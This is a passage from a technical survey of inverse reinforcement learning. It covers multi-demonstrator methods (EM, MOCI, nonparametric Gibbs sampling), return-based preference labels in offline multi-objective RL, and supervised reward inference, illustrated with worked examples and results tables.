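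Both kinds of criterion need a posterior that responds to new data. With Reward-EIG on the random grids, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk over 30 queries, while AVRIL stalled after about 10. The Lunar Lander comparison did not include ValueWalk. There, QVIRL started from one trajectory and could request ten-step demonstrations from any of 100 states. It did substantially better with either Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than with random requests. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner also varies the environment by choosing the transition function under which the demonstrator acts next. It needs up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transfers equally well.

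## Data from several demonstrators: inferring whose preference produced each trajectory

The methods above assume that a single reward explains all the demonstrations. Large datasets rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, traffic records mix drivers who want the shortest trip with drivers who want a pleasant one, and usually don't include each driver's preference.

A single reward fitted to such a pool may match no demonstrator's preferences. Suppose half the people who walk home past the flowerbed are hurried and half are careful, so S and L appear equally often in the pooled record. The best-fitting single reward gives S and L the same value. An agent trained on it would be indifferent between S and L, although every walker cares about either time or the flowers.

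Multi-intention IRL tries to infer several rewards and, at the same time, which one produced each trajectory. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) describe three early approaches. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave every trajectory its own reward, with a shared prior over the rewards. Babes and colleagues sorted trajectories into a fixed number of groups with one reward each, while Choi and Kim inferred the number of groups from the data.

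### Expectation-maximisation

Suppose there are $K$ types of demonstrator. Type $k$ has reward $r_k$ and produces a share $\rho_k$ of the trajectories. The learner does not know which type produced trajectory $\tau_i$, so it adds up the possibilities:

$$P(\tau_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, P(\tau_i \mid r_k), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, P(\tau_i \mid r_k).$$

$P(\tau_i \mid r_k)$ is the usual likelihood from the demonstrator model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood of the whole dataset. Differentiating $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to one type's reward gives

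$$\nabla_{r_k} \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \gamma_{ik}\, \nabla_{r_k} \log P(\tau_i \mid r_k), \qquad \gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\, P(\tau_i \mid r_k)}{\sum_j \rho_j\, P(\tau_i \mid r_j)}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, $\gamma_{ik}$ is the probability that type $k$ produced trajectory $i$. The gradient for type $k$'s reward is therefore the ordinary IRL gradient with each trajectory weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. Estimation is difficult because these probabilities and the rewards depend on each other.

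Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the rewards fixed and computes every $\gamma_{ik}$. The M-step holds the $\gamma_{ik}$ fixed, refits each reward to the trajectories weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, and sets each share $\rho_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over the trajectories. A round never lowers the likelihood if the M-step improves the fit, but EM can stop at a local optimum, and early assignment errors can reinforce themselves.

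Suppose each trajectory consists of one person's five walks home in a week. The table below shows the trajectories of four people. The learner assumes two equally common types and starts with a weak guess that type A takes route L with probability 0.6 and type B with probability 0.4. Because there are only two routes, refitting a type's reward amounts to computing the weighted fraction of walks that take L.

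| Five walks by one person | Probability of type A, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, L, L, L, L | 0.884 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| L, L, L, L, S | 0.771 | 0.975 | 0.998 |
| L, S, S, S, S | 0.229 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| S, S, S, S, S | 0.116 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Type A's probability of L after refitting | 0.773 | 0.892 | 0.899 |

The procedure converges on a type A that takes L about 90% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, A therefore values L above S by 2.19, and B values S above L by the same amount. These two types make the four records about 99 times more probable than a single indifferent type does.

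All of that evidence comes from knowing which walks belong to the same person. If the learner had the same 20 walks as 20 separate trajectories, ten L and ten S, one indifferent type would fit them exactly as well as an even mix of hurried and careful people. To detect a mixture, the learner needs trajectories long enough for a preference to show more than once.

The names A and B are arbitrary. Had the learner started with 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, it would have found the same two groups with the names exchanged and the same likelihood. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) states the general condition that even a well-behaved mixture is identifiable only "up to relabeling of the components". Someone therefore has to look at the inferred rewards to tell which group is the careful one. If the names switch between samples or runs, averaging the results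 for "type A" blends both groups and again produces a reward that describes no one. The two types must also start with different values, because if both begin at 0.5, every trajectory belongs equally to each and the EM estimates never change.

### Groups of real people

Most tests of these methods use simulated demonstrators, but Islam (2026) applied EM to data from students using a probability tutor in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*. Before each problem, a student chose whether to study a worked solution, solve the problem alone, or share the work with the tutor. Earlier research on such students had suggested that some want to learn, some want to finish quickly, and some want neither. Islam selected 53 demonstrations by students who had learned well. The method, EM-EDM, has the usual E-step, and its M-step fits each group's policy with energy-based distribution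 matching. This technique needs only recorded data and can handle more than 140 continuous features of the student's situation.

EM-EDM predicted students' choices better than four other ways of learning from demonstrations. One of these was the same matching technique with a single group, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of using several groups. EM-EDM also beat two reinforcement-learning policies trained on 2,716 and 1,819 trajectories. Its advantage held when Islam trained on one semester and predicted choices in a later one. Several groups also worked better than one in a comparison on three sets of hospital records about septic shock.

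These results are good evidence that students choose in different ways, but weaker evidence about what the students wanted, because two groups could share a goal and differ in what they already knew.

One person may also change goals partway through a trajectory. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), the E-step therefore computes the probability of each intention at each time step rather than for the whole trajectory. Another of Islam's methods cuts trajectories into coherent stretches before grouping them, and predicted behaviour better than methods that assume one reward throughout.

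### Different preferences under shared constraints

If nobody in the data ever steps on the flowerbed, they may all like flowers, or there may be a fence. Having several types in the data helps here, because a fence stops hurried people too. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, build on this with a method called MOCI, published in May 2026. It infers separate preference weights $w_k$ for each type and one set $C$ of forbidden states for everybody. The likelihood is the maximum-entropy one with the forbidden paths removed:

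$$P(\tau \mid C, w_k) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(C, w_k)} \quad \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The sum $Z(C, w_k)$ now covers only the permitted paths. MOCI runs the E-step and M-step as above, then searches for constraints among the states that no demonstrator visited. It adds the state that most raises the log-likelihood of the whole dataset, and repeats the search until the best remaining gain falls below a threshold.

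Forbidding a state removes paths from $Z$, which makes the remaining paths more probable. No observed path goes through a candidate state, so forbidding one can never lower the likelihood. Only the threshold stops MOCI from forbidding every unvisited state, and Shah and colleagues call setting it "arguably the most critical step". MOCI will forbid states that people merely disliked if the threshold is too low, and miss states that really are forbidden if it is too high.

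One test of MOCI used a grid of 36 squares with grass, rocks, ordinary ground and impassable water. One simulated expert preferred grass and the other rocks, and both walked from the same corner to the opposite one. MOCI received ten walks from each, shuffled and unlabeled. It correctly identified the water as impassable, and it inferred a strong positive weight on grass for one type of expert and on rocks for the other. It also wrongly classified as forbidden several squares that neither expert had visited. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error in identifying constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert.

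The obvious reading is that modelling two types produced this improvement, but an ablation by the same researchers suggests otherwise. They ran MOCI with one type and with two on data from two types, 50 times each:

| Measure | One type | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood per trajectory | −203.732 | −203.699 |
| Constraint error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of allowed squares wrongly forbidden | 2.19% | 2.06% |

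With only one type, MOCI's constraint error was already about a tenth of that of the earlier methods, so most of its advantage seems to come from other parts of the method. The gain in log-likelihood from adding a second type may well be statistically significant, as Shah and colleagues report, but it is tiny. It totals 0.66 over 20 trajectories, which makes the data about twice as probable. The Akaike information criterion, a common rule for comparing models, requires a gain of at least one per added parameter, and a second type adds several parameters, so an analyst who did not already know that there were two kinds of expert would have had no good reason to prefer two types.

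MOCI also takes the features of each state as given. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns both how well behaviour serves each of several values and how to group people who weigh those values similarly, but it uses stated preferences rather than demonstrations.

### Letting the data choose the number of types

MOCI needs $K$ in advance. With too few types, it merges different preferences into one distorted reward, and with too many it splits one preference in two. The usual alternative is the Chinese restaurant process, a prior that places no limit on the number of types. Customers enter a restaurant one by one, and each joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant $\alpha$. Here the customers are trajectories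 and the tables are types. Given the assignments of the other $N-1$ trajectories, the prior probabilities for trajectory $i$ are

$$P(\text{type } k) = \frac{n_k}{N - 1 + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{N - 1 + \alpha},$$

where $n_k$ counts the other trajectories of type $k$.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, July 2026) combines this prior with the Boltzmann likelihood. It uses a Gibbs sampler, which updates one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. In each pass, called a sweep, the sampler reassigns the trajectories one by one at random, with probability proportional to $n_k\,P(\tau_i \mid w_k)$ for an existing type and $\alpha\,P(\tau_i \mid w_{\text{new}})$ for a new type with weights $w_{\text{new}}$. It then proposes a small random change to each type's weights and accepts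 or rejects the change according to how well the new weights explain that type's trajectories.

The test environment was a grid of 100 squares containing coloured objects. A simulated "red-lover" and a simulated "blue-lover" each produced ten trajectories of 20 steps. After 500 sweeps with $\alpha = 5$, the sampler had found two types and assigned all 20 trajectories correctly, giving an adjusted Rand index of 1.000. This index compares groupings regardless of how the groups are named, and 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baseline, maximum-entropy IRL with one reward, necessarily scored 0 because it puts every trajectory in one group.

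The method sorted the trajectories correctly but did not infer the rewards correctly. Katupilla and Lakshminath scale the weight vectors to length 1 and report an average distance of 1.355 between the true weights and the nearest inferred ones. Two such vectors at right angles are 1.414 apart, so the inferred weights pointed in directions nearly unrelated to the true ones. The baseline's weights were closer, at an average distance of 1.194.

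With a third type, a "black-lover", the index dropped to 0.58. The default grid contained no blue objects, so the blue-lover was only avoiding red, and its walks looked much like the black-lover's. The learner can't use differences in reward to separate demonstrators who behave similarly. Of 20 other random grids, only one had all three colours, and the index there was 0.48. Although the paper reports that the sampler identified three types in all runs, on this grid it found three types only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two of them.

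The number of types also depends on $\alpha$ and on how long the sampler runs. In separate runs of 300 sweeps, the sampler found three types for $\alpha$ of 1, 3 or 5, and four for $\alpha$ of 7 or 10. Under the prior alone, the expected number of types for 20 trajectories is about 3.6 at $\alpha = 1$ and 8.5 at $\alpha = 5$. Katupilla and Lakshminath say that $\alpha$ needs tuning to the problem. Tuning is easy when the inferred types can be compared with the true groups, but much harder when those groups are unknown.

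Collecting more data may not settle the question. Miller and Harrison (2013) proved in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* that when the data come from a finite number of components, the posterior under this kind of prior does not concentrate on the true number. The result covers essentially all families of discrete distributions. Their companion note, *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013), shows that for data from a single bell curve, the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows.

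One partial remedy is to infer $\alpha$ along with everything else. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022) proves, for a family of one-dimensional distributions, that this restores convergence if the clusters are completely separate, while a fixed $\alpha$ fails even then. Katupilla and Lakshminath met neither condition, since they fixed $\alpha$ and their walkers overlapped. Another option is to put an ordinary prior on a finite $K$, which does converge for identifiable mixtures of continuous distributions. Neither guarantee covers trajectories on a grid as it stands. A few spurious small types do little harm if the aim is to predict behaviour, but the number of inferred types is a poor estimate of how many kinds of people there are.

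The arbitrary names also caused a practical failure. To save time, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several processors and merged the results after every sweep, treating two types as the same if their weights agreed to within a millionth. Each processor had adjusted its weights slightly, so the merge counted copies of the same type as different types. With 16 processors, the program reported 16 to 18 types and an index of 0.035.

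### Recorded objectives, hidden weights

In some datasets, the objectives are known and only the weights are missing. A robot's log may record its speed and energy use at every step but not how its operator weighted the two. Offline multi-objective reinforcement learning uses such logs to train one policy that accepts any preference weights $\omega$ as input.

Without trying actions out, a learner cannot reliably estimate the value of those missing from the log, so many methods add a behavioural-cloning term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this term makes the policy worse when the demonstrators' preferences differ from the target preference, which they call the preference-inconsistent demonstration problem. On data from a simulated four-legged robot, they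 trained one policy for the first objective alone and another for the second alone. When trained on all the data, the two policies behaved almost alike and did worse than the demonstrators. The policies improved steadily as Lin and colleagues removed the trajectories whose true preference weights differed most from the target.

That experiment used the true weights. When they are missing, Lin and colleagues compute a label from what the trajectory achieved:

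$$\hat\omega_\tau = \frac{R(\tau)}{\lVert R(\tau) \rVert_1}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the vector of rewards at step $t$, one for each objective, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. A trajectory that earned 300 for speed and 100 for saving energy gets the label (0.75, 0.25). To train for a target $\omega$, the learner keeps only the trajectories with

$$1 - \frac{\omega \cdot \hat\omega_\tau}{\lVert \omega \rVert\, \lVert \hat\omega_\tau \rVert} \le 2\theta.$$

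At $\theta = 0$ the label must match the target exactly, and at $\theta = 1$ the filter is off. The filter is far simpler than EM because it uses no demonstrator model, planning or types.

The main test was D4MORL, a collection of trajectories that Zhu, Dang and Grover presented in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023). They sampled preference weights, ran a pre-trained policy suited to each, and stored the weights with the trajectory. The "expert" data follow these policies exactly, and the "amateur" data include many random disturbances. Their method, PEDA, trains on the stored weights. The table compares PEDA's better variant with the simplest version of Lin and colleagues' method, with and without the filter. The scores are hypervolumes, which measure how much of the range of possible trade-offs a set of policies covers. Higher is better, and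 units differ between robots.

| Data | PEDA, given true weights | Return label, filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, amateur | 5.81 | 5.49 | 3.78 |
| Swimmer, amateur | 2.79 | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| HalfCheetah, amateur | 5.74 | 5.75 | 3.54 |
| Hopper, amateur | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.55 |
| Walker2d, amateur | 4.93 | 4.99 | 2.63 |
| Ant, expert | 6.08 | 5.75 | 4.16 |
| Swimmer, expert | 3.22 | 3.16 | 2.63 |
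| HalfCheetah, expert | 5.75 | 5.76 | 2.85 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d, expert | 5.05 | 4.92 | 3.99 |

The filter helped in all ten cases, often greatly, so on these robots the label carries information about the weights. The near-tie with PEDA is harder to interpret because PEDA mostly imitates, while Lin and colleagues' policies also learn from estimated values and, before the evaluation, could try out 30 trajectories per target to set the strength of the cloning term. A more expressive version of their method, based on a diffusion model, beat PEDA on four of the five amateur datasets, but with the filter off, so those wins can't be attributed to the label.

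The same goes for MOSB, a second collection that Lin and colleagues built from nine existing datasets whose demonstrators all had one fixed preference. The diffusion version beat PEDA on all nine, for instance by 3.56 to 1.17 on one HalfCheetah dataset. Nobody had recorded the true weights for these datasets, so Lin and colleagues gave PEDA their return labels instead, and they left the filter off in their own method. PEDA therefore trained on the labels and lost to a method that did not use them. This is unsurprising, since with a single true preference any variation in the labels is error, and many of the trajectories came from half-trained agents that differed in skill.

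### What the return label measures

The label records the outcomes a demonstrator got, which can differ from the demonstrator's preferences. Suppose someone puts weight 0.3 on saving time and 0.7 on sparing flowers. If they always pick the better route by those weights, they take L every evening and get the label (0, 1). At $\beta = 1$ they take L 59.9% of the time, and the label is about (0.40, 0.60). If the long route then floods on some evenings, the label shifts towards saving time, even though the person's weights haven't changed.

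Changing a feature's units moves the label and the true weights in opposite directions, which can make the label even less accurate. Suppose a robot travels 300 metres and saves 100 kilojoules, and its operator values a metre and a kilojoule equally. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the label is (0.75, 0.25). If the log gives the distance in kilometres, the label becomes (0.003, 0.997). But the operator values a kilometre a thousand times as much as a metre, so the true weights become (0.999, 0.001).

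D4MORL's rewards contain choices of this kind. In Hopper, the designers multiplied running speed by 1.5 and jumping height by 12. In HalfCheetah, an agent that stands still earns 1 per step on the speed objective, as a survival bonus, and 5 per step on the energy objective. An agent that cares only about saving energy, and therefore never moves, gets the label (0.17, 0.83). Zhu and colleagues rescale each objective in PEDA's inputs by its smallest and largest observed returns, because the objectives are different physical quantities. Rescaling the label in the same way would remove its dependence on units, but one unusually good trajectory would then change every label.

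An objective may also be hard to achieve on its own. The one-legged Hopper cannot run without leaving the ground, so Zhu and colleagues excluded a preference for only running from their data as unachievable. A demonstrator who wanted only to run would still earn reward for jumping, and the label would wrongly include a preference for jumping.

A little geometry shows when the label is right. Suppose the best achievable pairs of returns form a quarter of an ellipse that reaches $a$ on the first objective and $b$ on the second. The point that maximises $\omega_1 R_1 + \omega_2 R_2$ satisfies

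$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \frac{a^2\, \omega_1}{b^2\, \omega_2}.$$

When $a = b$, the curve is a circle around the origin and the label equals the true weights. If the first objective has twice the maximum of the second, a demonstrator with equal weights gets the label (0.8, 0.2). The label can therefore work well on robots whose designers have put the objectives on similar scales, but it can fail badly on logs where nobody has done this.

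In a later paper from the same group, *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) infer the weights from the actions in a few demonstrations instead of from returns. They do this much as *Promptable Behaviors* does, with a policy that accepts any weights, but they add a Gaussian posterior and also favour weights under which the policy's value estimates agree with the observed rewards. On D4MORL, 128 recorded steps from two trajectories were enough to infer weights close to the true ones, and the resulting policies did about as well as policies given the true weights.

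This avoids treating an achievement as a preference, but the policy needs training data that already include weights. For tasks with safety costs, where no such weights exist, Lin and colleagues return to the label, replacing each cost with its distance from the highest cost in the data. The weights they infer are then on the label's scale. These weights can identify a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, even if the scale is distorted, because training and inference use the same scale, but they do not show how much the demonstrator cared about safety.

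## The supervised position: learn the map from behaviour to reward

Most of the methods above need a formula for how a demonstrator's reward turns into behaviour, and people have many quirks that no formula includes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a mistake the Boltzmann formula cannot represent. Assuming the wrong bias may be worse. A learner that models the student as overvaluing immediate rewards may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

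Researchers have designed IRL methods for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, aversion to risk and mistaken beliefs about the environment. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, object that real people show all of these at once, along with others that nobody has modelled. People also point and gesture, which communicates a goal without achieving it. Schwarzer and colleagues propose collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a network to map the behaviour to the reward. The trained network serves as a learned posterior that takes new trajectories and returns a reward in one pass, without solving a new inference problem.

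### Why the network approximates the posterior mean

Suppose 1,000 people walk home once each, and researchers know that 500 of them are careful and 500 are hurried. If these people happen to follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, about 500 take L, and 73.1% of those are careful. The network must predict the reward of L from the route alone. That reward is 1 for a careful person and 0 for a hurried one. The network therefore makes the same prediction for everyone who took L, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their rewards for L, 0.731, which is also the number the Bayesian learner got from its formula.

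In general, for a state $s$ and trajectories $\tau$, the expected squared error of a prediction $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,\tau) - R(s))^2 \mid \tau\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(R(s) \mid \tau\big) + \big(f(s,\tau) - \mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid \tau]\big)^2.$$

The network cannot change the variance, so the best it can do is make the last term zero by predicting the posterior mean.

Nobody had to specify $\beta$. If careful people took L only 60% of the time and hurried people 40%, the network would learn to answer 0.6. If everyone took the route they liked less, it would learn to infer the opposite preference from each choice. The share of careful people in the training set supplies the prior. The supervised position therefore still has a prior and a demonstrator model, but both come from the choice of training examples.

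### Returning a distribution instead of a mean

A mean is enough for an agent that only maximises expected return, but not for a cautious one. If the network answers 0.5 for the reward of L, the person may be indifferent, or there may be an even chance that they love the long route or care nothing for it. To distinguish these cases, the network can output a distribution $q(R \mid \tau)$ and learn by minimising $-\log q(R \mid \tau)$ on the labelled examples. The expected loss is

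$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(R \mid \tau)\big] = H\big(p(R \mid \tau)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(R \mid \tau)\,\|\,q(R \mid \tau)\big),$$

where $p$ is the true posterior and $H$ is its entropy. The entropy is fixed, so the loss is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. The standard variational objective measures the divergence in the opposite direction and needs a formula for the likelihood, whereas this loss needs only pairs of behaviour and true reward.

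The family of distributions still matters. Suppose the network outputs a separate Gaussian for each route. After one demonstration of L, the reward of L has mean 0.731, the reward of S has mean 0.269, and both have a standard deviation of 0.443. One of the two rewards is 1 and the other is 0. An agent that treats the Gaussians as independent will calculate a standard deviation of 0.627 for the gap between L and S, instead of the correct 0.887, and will be too confident that L is better.

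### Learning how the demonstrator plans

Shah and colleagues used labelled behaviour to learn the map in the other direction, from reward to behaviour. Their method has two steps:

1. Train a value iteration network, whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm, to predict the demonstrator's policy from the map of a gridworld and its reward. The training set has 7,000 gridworlds with known rewards.
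2. Freeze the network. In each of 1,000 new gridworlds, adjust the reward by gradient descent until the network's predicted policy matches the demonstrator's.

The known rewards are necessary because, without any restriction on how the demonstrator plans, every reward is compatible with any behaviour. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that replaces the known rewards with an assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This version first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the unknown rewards together.

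The gridworlds had 14 by 14 squares, seven of them with a reward or penalty. Besides an optimal demonstrator, there were two that overvalued immediate rewards (only one of which anticipated its own temptation), one that planned only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the true reward that an agent earns by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging Shah and colleagues' scores over the two groups of demonstrators gives this table:

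| Planner used to infer the reward | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on simulated optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Network trained on simulated Boltzmann agents | 74.6 | 84.8 |
| Network trained on the demonstrator, with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 |
| Network started from optimal agents, then adjusted without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 |
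| Exact planner that assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 95.8 | 48.1 |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their scores support this only for the demonstrators without noise. For the noisy ones, the learned planner recovered nearly twice as much reward as the exact one. An exact planner with the right noise model might have beaten both, but they did not test one.

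A learner can predict behaviour well while being almost completely wrong about the reward. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on optimal agents and fitted the network and the rewards together from scratch, an agent acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting the demonstrators' actions in gridworlds with the walls moved. For optimal demonstrators, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training.

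### Supervised Reward Inference

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), the method of Schwarzer and colleagues, does not use a planner. For each training task, it needs some trajectories, which identify the task, and a separate collection of states labelled with their rewards. The labelled states don't have to appear in the trajectories, but they should cover the states an agent might later visit.

The network processes a task in three stages:

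1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads each trajectory as a sequence of observations, without the actions, and turns it into 100 numbers.
2. A set transformer, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs, combines the trajectories into a task embedding $\psi$ of 256 numbers.
3. The reward head, a small network, takes $\psi$ and an encoding of a state $s$ and outputs the predicted reward of $s$.

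With $K$ tasks, $M$ labelled states per task and trajectories $\mathcal{T}_k$ for task $k$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{KM} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \Big( g_\theta\big(s_{kj}, f_\theta(\mathcal{T}_k)\big) - r_{kj} \Big)^2,$$

where $f_\theta$ is the trajectory encoder (stages 1 and 2) and $g_\theta$ is the reward head. The encoder runs only once per task. Reinforcement learning then calls the reward head at every step.

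Schwarzer and colleagues prove that SRI is asymptotically Bayes-optimal. As the number of training tasks grows, the inferred reward approaches the posterior mean in every state, and the expected return of the best policy for that reward approaches the highest achievable from the same evidence. If the inferred reward is within $\delta$ of the posterior mean in every state, the policy's expected return is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below that maximum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in their robot experiments, the loss is at most $20\delta$.

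The proof requires that:

- the state and action spaces are compact (closed and bounded, in the familiar cases) and returns are bounded;
- the networks in the chosen family respond smoothly to their inputs, and one of them represents the posterior mean exactly;
- training finds the global minimum of the loss;
- the labelled states cover the whole state space;
- new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training trajectories.

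Nobody can guarantee that training a real network will reach the global minimum. Even at that minimum, the theorem shows only that the network makes the best use of the available evidence. If the behaviour contains no information about the reward, a Bayes-optimal network returns the average reward of its training tasks.

On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, SRI scored close to the maximum for all 12 demonstrators and matched or beat the learned planner on every one. It used 5,000 gridworlds for training and 2,000 for validation, the same total number of labelled examples as the learned planner. This suggests that the planner network was the main obstacle in the earlier work. However, the version of SRI in this test received the demonstrator's complete policy, which gives the probability of every action in every square and contains much more information than a few trajectories would.

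Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI on trajectories from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In "reach", the arm must move to a hidden goal, and in "pick-place" it must carry an object there. A score of 1 means being at the goal throughout, and 0 means being no closer than at the start. The demonstrations were deliberately bad. In one pick-place test, the arm gestured towards the goal but never touched the object. After training on 1,280 tasks, SRI inferred rewards from these gestures, and policies trained on those rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for policies trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less, but they had no labelled tasks to learn from, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of labels than for the algorithm.

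Even very misleading behaviour is harmless if the network can undo the distortion. In another test the arm reached for $o + \alpha(g - o)$, where $g$ is the goal's horizontal position and $o$ is a fixed point. At $\alpha = -1$ this is the goal's mirror image, which the network can learn to reflect back. At $\alpha = 0$ the arm would head for the same point wherever the goal was, so training could not recover the goal's position.

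The next table shows how much data SRI needs for the "hard" demonstrations, in which the arm draws a circle around the goal's mirror image.

| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reach | Pick-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
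| Policy trained on the true reward | | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Eighty reach tasks might be few enough for people to demonstrate by hand. The largest training set has 12.8 million labelled states, which is realistic only if a program can compute the rewards. (The three best pick-place scores are within chance of each other, since their standard errors are 0.05 to 0.07.)

Most failures came from gaps in the labelled states. The squared-error loss keeps the average error small, but reinforcement learning drives the agent towards states where the network most overestimates the reward. In pick-place, fitting the large bonus for success made the network less accurate on the smaller rewards for grasping, and many policies never picked the object up. Schwarzer and colleagues partly fixed this by raising the share of pick-place states in training from 5% to 20%, so SRI replaces some of the modelling effort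 it avoids with work on the data.

They also tested a variant that predicts only the three coordinates of the goal. With 80 training tasks, it scored 0.93 on reach and 0.76 on pick-place, far better than SRI with the same number of tasks. SRI evidently needs much of its data to learn the form of the reward. Predicting only coordinates avoids this, but it requires knowing in advance that the task is to get something to a position.

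### Where the labelled behaviour comes from

Ideally, the training examples would come from real people on tasks with known rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues cite several studies that collected such data, but those studies used it to estimate a few parameters of a demonstrator model, such as $\beta$ or a person's beliefs about how the environment works. SRI has to learn the entire map, and its demonstrators were all programs. Labels are also less certain with real people. Researchers can ask or pay someone to spare the flowers, but the person may still want to get home, so a label based on the instruction may not match what the person wanted.

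Simulation avoids both problems. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2023) trains an agent that accepts any preference weights, runs it with many different weights, and records the total reward it earns on each objective. The method, called dynamic-weight preference inference (DWPI), then trains a small network to predict the weights from these totals.

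The DWPI network takes essentially the same input as Lin and colleagues' return label, but it learns how to convert returns to weights. In the ellipse example, a demonstrator with equal weights got the label (0.8, 0.2). A DWPI network would have been trained on such returns paired with the weights (0.5, 0.5), so it would output those weights. Changing the units would not matter, as long as the training data used the same ones.

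In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the test environments, a submarine chooses among ten treasures and incurs a penalty for each step it travels. DWPI inferred a weight on treasure in the right range for all ten, while two earlier methods got eight or nine right. The results also illustrate the posterior mean. Any weight on treasure from 0.51 to 1 leads to the same choice, and for that choice the network returned 0.75, close to the middle of the range. Lu and colleagues count this as correct because it produces the same behaviour. In a different environment, however, someone with a weight of 0.55 might behave quite differently from someone with a weight of 0.95.

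DWPI was less successful in Item Gathering, a game with three colours of items and a second player who wants only the red ones. Lu and colleagues tested three kinds of demonstrator who valued the other player's success. From optimal demonstrations, the network inferred nearly identical weights for all three. One of them had a weight of 0.30 on collecting red items, but the network inferred 0.07. DWPI still had a lower average error than the earlier methods.

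Once trained, DWPI infers the weights behind a new trajectory in less than a second, whereas the earlier methods must train new agents for each one. In the slowest environment, where training the simulated agent takes most of the time, DWPI reduced the total time for a single inference by only about 16%, so it is most useful when there are many demonstrators.

To prepare the network for imperfect people, Lu and colleagues made 75% of the training examples suboptimal by adding unnecessary steps. DWPI then remained accurate on suboptimal test demonstrations, but these had the same kind of flaw, one or two extra steps. In the journal version of *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) instead have the simulated agent choose among its best few actions with Boltzmann probabilities. This is more general, but it uses the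 Boltzmann formula that the supervised position was meant to replace.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu et al., 2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that needs no reward labels. It trains on trajectories from many related tasks, with no record of which task each one served. An encoder turns a trajectory into a latent variable $m$, a short list of numbers that stands for the task, and a reward network $R(s,a,m)$ takes $m$ as an input. PEMIRL trains the two networks together, so that a policy optimised for $R(\cdot,\cdot,m)$ produces trajectories like those of the demonstrators. An additional term makes $m$ informative about the trajectory, since the reward network could otherwise ignore $m$. After training, the encoder can infer $m$ from a single new trajectory, which gives a reward function for that task.

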